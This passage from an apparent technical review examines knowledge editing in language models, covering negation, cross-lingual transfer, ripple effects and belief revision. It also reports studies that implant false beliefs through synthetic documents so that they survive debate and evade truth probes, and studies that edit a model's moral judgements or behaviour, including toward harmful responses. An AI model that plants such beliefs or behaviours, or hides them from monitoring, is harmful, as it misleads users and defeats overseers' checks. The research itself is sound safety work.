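The benchmark's locality questions are harder than CounterFact's because they concern other facts about the same subject. For example, after an edit changes who the model says is OpenAI's chief scientist, its answer about the chief executive has to stay the same. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fewer than 40% of answers stayed the same after ROME or MEMIT edits. One would expect this weakness from a key that depends only on the subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can't detect it because they name different subjects.

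### Negated prompts

A model that has learned a new fact should not repeat it when the prompt is negated. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* gives the example of a CounterFact edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but when "not" is added to the prompt, almost any answer except "English" would be acceptable.

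The experiment tested nine methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET, RECT and PRUNE, on two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, with extra protection for earlier edits. The facts came from four datasets: CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact. The edit prompt and the test prompt could each be positive or negated, giving four combinations. The table shows how often models edited with MEMIT produced exactly the edit's answer, which should be often if the prompts are both positive or both negated, and rarely otherwise.

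| Model and dataset | Positive edit, positive test | Negated edit, negated test | Positive edit, negated test | Negated edit, positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 98.2% | 97.8% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 95.6% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 73.7% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 93.4% | 84.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
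| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 43.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 39.4% |

The choice of method made little difference on Llama. After positive edits, the model gave the new answer on 67–77% of negated CounterFact prompts, 83–89% of negated ZsRE prompts and 52–65% of negated MQuAKE prompts across the nine methods.

Wiki-Counterfact is an exception, with only 4–8%. The paper states that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets and that wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact than elsewhere, but its tables show the opposite for negated tests. On this dataset, the word "not" clearly changed what the model wrote, but it did not make the model treat the new answer as the false one. After MEMIT edits to Llama, the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 80.3% of negated prompts,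 although the old answer would have made those sentences true.

A separate test avoids negation by asking the model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. On CounterFact, Llama labelled 76.5% of the new facts true after AlphaEdit edits and 64.6% after MEMIT edits. Qwen labelled 31.2% true after AlphaEdit and 37.3% after MEMIT, even though it completed 86.0% and 93.4% of the original prompts with the new answer. The rates were lowest on MQuAKE, where no method exceeded 35% on Llama and eight of the nine were between 11% and 17% on Qwen.

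Scores on this test can be too low or too high. The scoring drops facts that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those that changed from true to false, which lowers the scores. But every test statement is one the model should accept, so a model that answered "True" to everything would score perfectly. This may explain why EMMET on Qwen scored 74.1% on MQuAKE with an efficacy of only 38.2%.

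### Whether edits exploit shortcuts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little carefully chosen noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The noise adds no gibbon features to the picture, but it works because networks contain shortcuts through which meaningless changes can produce almost any output. Editing similarly involves searching for a small change that makes the model write "English", and the objective does not include cases where "English" would be wrong. The edit could therefore link "Darrieux" directly to "English", bypassing the rest of the sentence. The paper concludes that precise editing conflicts with learning the full meaning of a fact, and that this problem is intrinsic to the approach.

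The way the edits are made explains part of the result. The edited key comes from "Darrieux", so it can't reflect a "not" that appears later. For the negated edit "is not English", the method searches for a vector at "Darrieux" that makes "English" probable after "is not". The objective specifies only a prompt and the words that should follow it, so it can't express a denial. The model then also writes "English" after the positive prompt, which would be likely even if it understood negation perfectly.

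The position of the key can't explain everything, because it is the same in an unedited model, whose later layers can still take "not" into account. The Wiki-Counterfact results suggest that they sometimes do so after an edit as well. The difference may be that the target vector pushes so directly towards one word that "not" can change little. The search for that vector makes the new answer almost certain, and in Benz and colleagues' Elon Musk example that answer appeared many layers earlier than the original had.

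This explanation is close to the paper's idea of a shortcut, but it places the fault in the search for the vector, not in the closed-form update. The search could include negated prompts and penalise the new answer after them. MEMIT-Merge already finds single vectors that lead to different answers after different prompts, so this is at least plausible. The paper doesn't test such a search, so its experiments don't establish its claim that the conflict is intrinsic.

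The experiments also lack two controls. They do not test the unedited model on negated prompts. If Llama often writes "French" after "is not" before any edit, the edited fact is no worse in this respect than an ordinary one. They also do not test the model after a single edit, and 2,000 edits may have damaged its general ability to use the word "not".

### Contexts that bring the old answer back

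Edited models can also return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) preceded the edit prompt with a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, or a question containing it. In one case, an edited Llama 3 model correctly named Donald Trump as president, but went back to Joe Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

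The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the old answer on the CounterFact cases. Without the added text, all three methods had 100% efficacy under the comparison rule.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated old answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues first tried the texts on models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. The figures therefore measure how often each method fails on these known failures, not how often edits fail in general. AlphaEdit was not used in the selection, yet it failed at least as often as the others on two of the three texts, so its projection evidently gives no protection here.

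To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's internal states with and without the added text. At the subject's last token, the text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer appeared later, when certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) carried it to the last token of the prompt. After ROME edits, switching off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer cut its average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the old answer stayed ahead and these heads can't be the only cause.

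Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads encode the original knowledge, which an edit to a feed-forward matrix would leave in place. But all three texts contain the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. Repeating a wrong name ten times might also override a fact the model learned in ordinary training. A comparison with unedited facts would show whether edited facts are easier to override. A test using a text that hints at the old answer without naming it would show whether the heads encode the answer or copy it.

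### Edits made in one language

An edit made in English may barely affect the model's answers in other languages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in five languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.0% of edits in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

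The gap between languages is wider when measured by how far each edit shifted the log-probability of the new answer relative to the old, which Verma and colleagues also recorded. The average shift was 7.86 in English and 4.63 in German, which multiplies the odds in favour of the new answer by about 2,600 and 100 respectively. In Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Poor transfer between languages accounts for only part of this weakness, since even an edit made and tested in Hindi raised the odds by a factor of only 2.3.

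ROME's formula makes it possible to split the failure into parts. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the keys for the same subject in English and Hindi, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the residuals that separate searches find for the two languages. An English edit changes the value at the Hindi key by $\alpha r_1$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^T C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

is the same overlap that determines how much an edit spreads to any other key. The Hindi edit would have needed $r_2$. Writing $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_\perp$, with $r_\perp$ perpendicular to $r_1$, the shortfall is $(\gamma - \alpha) r_1 + r_\perp$, and by Pythagoras' theorem

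$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1 \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}.$$

The first term arises when the wrong amount of the English change reaches the Hindi key. The second arises when the Hindi edit requires a different direction, which rescaling the English edit cannot produce. At layer 20 of Llama, $\alpha$ was 0.025 for Hindi and $\gamma$ was 0.231, while the perpendicular part was 0.90 times as long as $r_1$. The second term made up 93% to 96% of the total in all four languages. Choosing the best layer for each fact still left the perpendicular part at 0.77 to 0.80. Verma and colleagues therefore see the difference in direction as the main obstacle.

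The paper's control experiment weakens that reading. The perpendicular part was still 0.72 for an English paraphrase of the edited fact, even though edits often carry over to paraphrases. Many different vectors can make a model give the same answer, so two searches can return nearly perpendicular residuals even if either one would have worked for both prompts. The total shortfall also predicted failures poorly. Its rank correlation with the success lost by editing in English instead of the target language was between 0.11 and 0.22. An $\alpha$ of 0.025 might be a sufficient explanation, because it means only 2.5% of the English change reaches the Hindi key.

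Verma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama so that the same subject had similar internal vectors in different languages. They then repeated the ROME edits.

| Language | Share of the English change that arrives ($\alpha$), before → after | Length of perpendicular part, before → after | Efficacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
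| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

Much more of the change now carried over to the other languages, but efficacy clearly improved only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. Poor overlap between keys is therefore not the whole problem. The direction of the change probably matters too, possibly because the search rewards particular words. A vector that makes the model write "Rome" won't necessarily make it write the Hindi name.

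The test also has limits. The fine-tuning reduced accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual reasoning test, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Only 50.8% of ROME's edits succeeded on CounterFact even in English, perhaps because they were made at layer 20, much later than the layers that most work on Llama 3 edits. Until a method transfers more reliably, anyone who needs a correction to hold in several languages has to make and test the edit in each one.

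## Consequences of an edited fact and resistance to challenge

Changing a fact changes the answers to many other questions, whereas rewording or translating a question leaves its answer the same. When Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister in July 2024, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister's wife?" changed from Akshata Murty to Victoria Starmer, and 10 Downing Street, the official residence, had a new occupant. Anyone who knew how these facts are connected could work out the new answers from the news that Starmer had become prime minister.

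### Why the consequences do not follow by themselves

An editor would treat this news as one triple, with "United Kingdom" as the subject, "prime minister" as the relation and "Keir Starmer" as the new object. The table shows how the edit should affect the answers to four questions.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Contains the edited subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | Yes |
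| Who is the wife of the United Kingdom's prime minister? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer | Yes |
| Who lives at Number 10? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | No |
| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London | Yes |

To answer the question about the wife, the model must first find the prime minister and then that person's wife. The edited key occurs in the question, so the new value enters the computation. But the search for the target vector optimised only for the words "Keir Starmer" after a particular prompt, not for whether later layers could use the vector to look up Starmer's wife.

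The answer to the question about Number 10 is harder to change with an edit, because the question doesn't contain the edited key. If the model has separately stored "Rishi Sunak" under "Number 10", a change stored under "United Kingdom" doesn't alter that association. The answer to the question about the capital has to stay the same, even though that question contains the edited subject. The update formula has no term for changing the first answer or for preserving the second.

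### Tests of related facts

Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, were among the first to test such consequences. RippleEdits tests facts connected to the edited one, and MQuAKE uses questions that take several steps to answer, like the one about the prime minister's wife. On both benchmarks, edits carried over poorly to facts that followed from them.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how edits spread between general and specific knowledge. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, from general facts (such as what the DNA double helix is) to specific ones (such as the year it was discovered). They then applied AlphaEdit at each level in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They report that edits often altered related facts that should have stayed the same, and that edited models supported contradictory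 statements in different contexts. Of the open-ended answers from edited models, 35% showed unwanted spreading and 30% showed contradictions, compared with 15% and 12% for a method designed to make models forget.

The multiple-choice results are much less informative. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and many of the plotted accuracies are near or below that. Luo and colleagues describe edits to leaf facts as nearly perfect, but their comparison of the three levels shows accuracies of only about 20% to 23.5%. They also write in the introduction that spreading is worst at the higher levels, but in the results that it is worst at the lower ones. The study is reasonable evidence that edits create contradictions, but not that an edit's success depends on a fact's place in the hierarchy.

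*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that an edited fact's consequences are missing because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. The researchers trained a single mask over the edited weights that reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of held-out edits. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The old facts must therefore still be in the network. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) similarly concludes that editing methods can produce the target answer without changing the underlying belief. Xie and colleagues had already brought old answers back by mentioning them in the prompt.

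Suppression could explain why a two-step question still leads to Akshata Murty. It isn't needed to explain the Number 10 failure, because the edit may not have affected that answer at all.

### What an edit request leaves open

Some of these failures may come from the task itself. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that editing is a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a general answer. The paper lists twelve open problems, and several concern what an edited model ought to say.

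A new fact is often consistent with several different sets of other facts. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If it learns that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, nothing in that fact favours one new address over another. A benchmark that marks one answer as correct in such cases would test for a consequence that doesn't follow from the new fact.

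The right conclusion also depends on what else the agent believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. Observing the apple settles whether all ravens are black if it is the last unobserved object, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and a tester who doesn't know the model's background beliefs can't tell a faulty revision from a reasonable one.

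Edit requests also come without a source or context. A CounterFact-style edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower there or Gustave Eiffel built it there, and these have different consequences for the history of Paris. Other consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

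Finally, it isn't clear that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. Its training text comes from many authors, so the model may represent what different people believe and answer as whichever of them fits the context. An edit might then change one of these simulated speakers and leave the others unchanged. Training on human feedback pushes models towards consistent, truthful answers, but nobody knows how far it gives them beliefs of their own.

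These arguments show that some benchmark tests are unfair, but they don't explain every failure. If a model can already name Starmer's wife, and an edit adds the fact that he is prime minister, the model contains all the information needed to name the prime minister's wife.

### A test with known consequences

To distinguish failures of the editing method from problems with the task itself, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct consequences of an edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affected the probabilities of various occupations. They generated 204 million tokens of text from this world and used it to train a language model with 83 million parameters, which memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

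Their standard of comparison was a Bayesian agent that learns by counting. If the text states $n_o$ times that subject $s$ has object $o$ for relation $r$, the agent's probability for that object is

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}.$$

For a dependent fact such as occupation, the agent averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u).$$

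Here $r_u$ is the relation that comes first (education) and $r_d$ is the one that depends on it (occupation). Suppose an edit leaves the agent 95% sure that someone attended an architecture school where 60% of graduates become architects, and 5% sure that they attended a college where 2% do. The probability that this person is an architect is then $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.02$, or about 57%. The calculation treats an edit as a number of new observations, so the agent also has a measure of how strong the new evidence is.

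Hase and colleagues made 5,000 edits to the language model and compared its answers with the agent's. The lower row of the table covers only edits that should have changed the most likely answer for the dependent fact.

| Edits | The edited fact | Dependent fact, same subject | Same relation, another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96% → 100% | 93% → 76% | 92% → 91% |
| Those that should change the dependent fact | 90% → 100% | 97% → 1% | 91% → 90% |

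The edits worked and barely affected other subjects, so they would have done well on the usual measures. But when a new place of education should have changed someone's most likely occupation, the model gave the right occupation only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit changed which university Grace Stone Coates had attended, the model, unlike the agent, did not make "politician" her most likely occupation. It also did not accept the statement that the new fact "is true", even though it now completed the sentence correctly.

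The underspecified task can't explain this result, because here the right answer was known exactly. But the result still calls for caution, because the editing method used gradient descent, not a closed-form solution, to train a rank-one change to the second feed-forward matrices, the kind ROME edits. The model was also tiny and had never properly learned words such as "not" and "true", so its logical errors were already large before any edit. And if the model had memorised each person's occupation separately, without a rule linking it to education, no method could have changed the occupation by editing the education fact.

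### How one edit distorts the relations among other entities

Edits can also alter the stored relations that a model needs to work out consequences. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer model trained on 2,048 invented entities. The entities are arranged in three rings, each containing all of them in a different order. For every entity, the model learned which entities lie one to four steps away, clockwise and anticlockwise, in each ring.

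The facts in a ring constrain one another tightly. Suppose part of a ring runs 1, 2, 3, 4, and an edit makes 3 the next entity after 1. Then the entity two steps after 1 should become 4, and the entity just before 3 should become 1. The edit doesn't specify where 2 now belongs, so a version of the problem of many possible worlds arises even in this simple setting.

Before any edit, the model's internal vectors for the entities formed the same rings when projected onto a plane. A ROME edit distorted the rings, sometimes beyond recognition, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and at combining them. Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". The damage was greater when the new answer was further from the old one on the ring. The same thing happened in pretrained Llama and Mamba models with the days of the week, which these models also represent as a ring.

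ROME's formula suggests why. If neighbouring entities have similar keys, an edit moves their values by similar but unequal amounts and stretches the ring along the residual. A more distant answer probably needs a longer residual, which disturbs the other values more.

The link between the distortion and the lost abilities is less certain, because a larger edit could cause both independently. A two-layer model also has few other places to store the same information. In a large model, a single sound edit usually does little measurable harm to general ability, so complete shattering is probably not normal there. The experiment is more convincing for closely related entities, such as days, months or the cities of one country, whose representations depend on their relations to one another.

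### Measuring how deeply a model holds a fact

An edited model might give the new answer, and even some of its consequences, but drop it when someone objects. The most detailed study of this is *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), which defines "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

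| Grade of plausibility | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | A 2024 uprising against the Assad regime failed |

Each fact came with several paragraphs of background describing a world in which it was true. This partly addresses the criticism that edit requests lack context. For example, the background on inverse-cube gravity can specify whether the length of the year changes.

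Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting these accounts. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the account into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject with an old and a new object. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

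### Use in tasks and estimates

The first tests asked about the false facts only indirectly. For example, to test the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They used a second language model to classify each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one, and excluded unclear responses.

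Prompting and synthetic documents made models use the false facts in these tests, except for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact but not a coherent account.

Another false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered by a Dr Elena Marconi. Asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents built the new version around this effect and cited Marconi's research. Asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes in behavioural finance, the prompted model mentioned the effect as a reason for the programmes' growth, while the AlphaEdit model produced a sensible estimate of $23.4 million without mentioning the effect.

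Results for events after the cutoff are hard to interpret. The true events were surprising, so the unedited model already rated many of the false versions as more plausible than the true ones. It also refused to answer about half of the direct questions, compared with a fifth for the fine-tuned model, and the scores exclude these refusals.

### Scrutiny and debate

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

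Under this pressure, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. With the warning in place, the document-trained model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had rejected it. During the debate, the document-trained model defended its answer with details from the background account, such as high turnout in rural counties.

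Longer reasoning also hardly changed belief in six implanted facts. The researchers tested this in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, by varying the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Egregiously false facts were the main exception. A model trained to accept inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Plausibility, taken as the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

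Detailed contrary evidence also weakened the implanted facts considerably, especially when it appeared to come from a web search. But false search results moved the unedited model about as far in the other direction. The effect may reflect how readily models accept what is in their context, so it is only weak evidence that the implanted facts are shallow.

### What probes find inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also looked for traces of disbelief in the model's activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to distinguish true statements from false ones on unrelated topics, then applied it to the implanted facts. When a false fact had been implanted by prompting or document training, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, again except when the implanted fact was egregiously false.

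Prompted models passed this test and then dropped the same facts when challenged, so passing it is not enough to establish belief. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted by document training and 20 further facts left alone. The researchers trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics, including implanted ones, and tested them on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it, so no linear probe trained this way could distinguish the most plausible implanted facts from real knowledge.

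The model may have believed some of the facts that the probes caught. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on a feature for how normal or expected something is. Implanting true facts by the same method controls for some of these traces, but perhaps not all.

### Whether the comparison with AlphaEdit was fair

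AlphaEdit was built for short facts with a clear subject and object, and none of the 24 accounts had that form. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a claim that the 2022 Kansas amendment passed "by a surprisingly narrow margin". Shortening the claim loses the context that connects it to the other claims, but keeping that context makes the key depend on many words besides the subject. They tried different ways of rewriting the claims and many rewrites of each one, but adding rewrites did not consistently improve the results.

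The edits probably also conflict because they share a subject. Splitting an account of the Kansas vote produces many claims about the same amendment, and edits to the same subject usually interfere with each other. That would explain why AlphaEdit could implant one part of a story and lose the rest. MEMIT-Merge might have done better, but the study did not include it.

The appendix also describes AlphaEdit as changing the up-projection, the first matrix of the feed-forward block, but AlphaEdit edits the second. This may be an error only in the text, but if the code also edited the first matrix, the experiment tested a different method from the published AlphaEdit.

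Document training used far more text. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact to generate. Training typically implanted the false facts only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so it would probably also have failed with a few dozen sentences.

The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. When the researchers kept the number at 40,000 but made every document a paraphrase of the background account, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. This is close to the usual pattern for edited facts, even though the experiment used no closed-form update. AlphaEdit's search for the target vector likewise uses little more than the claim itself, so its narrow examples could explain much of its failure to generalise.

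The size of the weight change appears to matter less. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with rank-one changes. These have the same form as a single ROME edit, but this kind of training normally adjusts many matrices at once. After one pass through the documents, the rank-one models did much worse than models with the usual rank of 64, but after ten passes they again held the false facts strongly. Small changes to each matrix are evidently enough for a model to maintain a fact under scrutiny, but the study did not test whether a closed-form method could find such changes if its targets came from equally varied text.

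## Editing moral judgements and agent behaviour

A fact editor needs a subject, a relation and an object, so editing a moral value requires writing it in that form. *CounterMoral* uses an action as the subject, a verb phrase as the relation and a short verdict as the object. One edit changes the verdict for cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". ROME takes the key from the last token of the action, "exam", and searches for a vector there that makes the model write the new verdict.

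In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use this form and a second one, in which the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do in it. They call both "Behavior Editing". For the second form, a language model first shortens the situation to a phrase. For example, a student talking with group mates about who did what becomes "discussing group project contributions". The prompt is then a question about how the model would behave when doing that.

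### What the format leaves out

A value applies to an open-ended range of actions. Someone who thinks cheating is wrong will condemn forms of it that are new to them, however someone describes them. A triple, however, attaches the moral judgement to one phrase. This matters less for facts about the Eiffel Tower, because nearly every sentence about it contains its name, but cheating on an exam has no standard name and people describe it in many ways.

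Shortening a situation can also remove facts that a judgement depends on. In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak and whose family has asked for an end to the suffering. The shortened version, "doctor asked to euthanize non-communicative terminal patient", omits the family and the suffering. The edit then attaches one response to every case that fits this phrase.

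A reason may come too late in the prompt to affect the key. If "to feed a starving child" follows "Stealing from a store", the edit pushes towards its verdict as strongly as it would without the reason, although the reason can still affect the output through later layers.

A triple also cannot specify how strongly the model should hold a value or which other values can override it. Some of the edits hardly concern values. One of *CounterMoral*'s utilitarian edits replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects. Both answers can be true, so a model could switch between them without changing its values.

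### The case for editing values

Developers usually shape a model's values with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards answers people prefer. This requires many human judgements and a long training run, and it changes many values at once in ways that are hard to inspect. A closed-form edit requires one example and has an explicit target. It makes a known change to a known matrix, so a developer can store the change separately and subtract it later.

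*CounterMoral* argues that developers could use editing to adapt one base model to different cultures, or to update it as norms change. Huang, Tan and colleagues make a similar case for agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. If an agent misbehaves in one kind of situation, an edit could correct it there, while general safety training might make it too cautious elsewhere. They also report that a single edit can improve a model's moral choices more broadly, which would let developers align a model with very little effort.

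The argument that weight edits save time and compute is strong when the alternative is human-feedback training but weak when it is light fine-tuning. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.0 seconds for a ROME edit and 0.2 seconds for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning.

The other two arguments are also in tension, because a developer who wants a precise correction needs the model's other judgements to stay the same, while one who wants broad improvement needs them to change. It therefore matters which effect an edit has.

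### Rewording the verb and rewording the action

*CounterMoral* tested how far edits to moral judgements generalise in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 generated 300 specific actions for each of four ethical theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules; utilitarianism, by consequences; virtue ethics, by character; and care ethics, by relationships. It also wrote a common verdict and an unusual one for each action, and the edits replaced the common verdict with the unusual one.

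Ten test prompts per edit reworded the verb, and ten more reworded the action. A prompt counted as a success if the new verdict was the model's top output. The table shows average scores, where 1.00 is perfect.

| Method | Edited sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA (low-rank fine-tuning) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
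| SERAC (edits stored outside the model) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE (examples placed in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME's key explains the drop from 0.79 to 0.27. The edit takes full effect on both "Stealing from a store is seen as" and "Stealing from a store is considered" because they have the same key, but only partial effect on "Taking goods without payment is seen as", which has a different key. The paper gives essentially the same explanation. CounterFact's reworded prompts don't reveal this weakness because they keep the subject's name.

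The paper also suggests that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is more widely distributed in the network than factual knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show this. Whether an edit succeeds is poor evidence of where a model stores something, as Hase and colleagues found for facts. A key tied to one phrase would also give LoRA the same advantage even if moral judgements were stored exactly like facts.

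LoRA's advantage could be overstated, because a model that wrote "creativity" after almost any action would also pass the reworded tests. The researchers tried to rule this out with a locality test, which used ten related prompts for which the old verdict still fitted. The standard measure gave every method a perfect score, so they replaced it with the average change in a word's probability, which was at most 0.003 for every method. If the word was already very improbable after these prompts, its probability could hardly fall, so the scores are weak evidence about side effects. The researchers call this evaluation limited.

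GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and edits may generalise to more rewordings in newer models. In a smaller test with 30 broad actions per theory, ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions in Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.30 in GPT-2 XL, so more than half still failed in the larger model. Scores for reworded verbs hardly differed between the two models. Llama 2 probably produces more similar keys for different descriptions of the same action.

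Making many edits together did not change the pattern. When MEMIT wrote all 300 specific actions for a theory into GPT-2 XL at once, the average scores were 0.93 on the edited sentences, 0.80 with the verb reworded and 0.26 with the action reworded.

It is also unclear how often the edits overturned an existing judgement. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the common and unusual verdicts similar probabilities in care ethics and virtue ethics. *CounterMoral* argues that moving a model away from common verdicts is a demanding test, so success suggests that editing could also make the changes developers want. That argument is weaker for these two theories, because the model didn't clearly favour the common verdicts to begin with.

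### Results on the behaviour benchmark

Huang, Tan and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets or parts of datasets. It has three tiers of increasing difficulty: everyday social norms, fairly clear moral judgements, and ambiguous dilemmas. The model chooses between actions in only 201 scenarios. In the other 800 it gives a judgement, so the benchmark mostly tests stated judgements about behaviour. Even in the 201, the model only answers questions in text, with no tools to use or task to carry out.

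The main experiments compared ROME, FT-M and in-context editing, which states the desired behaviour in the prompt. In nine open-weight models, ROME and FT-M reliably produced the target response in the edited scenario, whether the target was ethical or harmful. Editing judgements and editing actions worked about equally well. In-context editing was less consistent. The paper presents these results as bar charts and describes additional tests with MEMIT and LoRA as broadly comparable. Efficacy here covers only the edited scenario, so it corresponds to the edited-sentence column in *CounterMoral*, where ROME was also nearly perfect.

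The results for 20 proprietary models come from prompting alone, since nobody outside the companies can edit their weights. Newer models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 resisted harmful prompts better than older ones. This doesn't show that they would resist a weight edit, because an edit changes the computation that produces the answer rather than adding an instruction the model can decline.

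### Whether one edit changes a model's values

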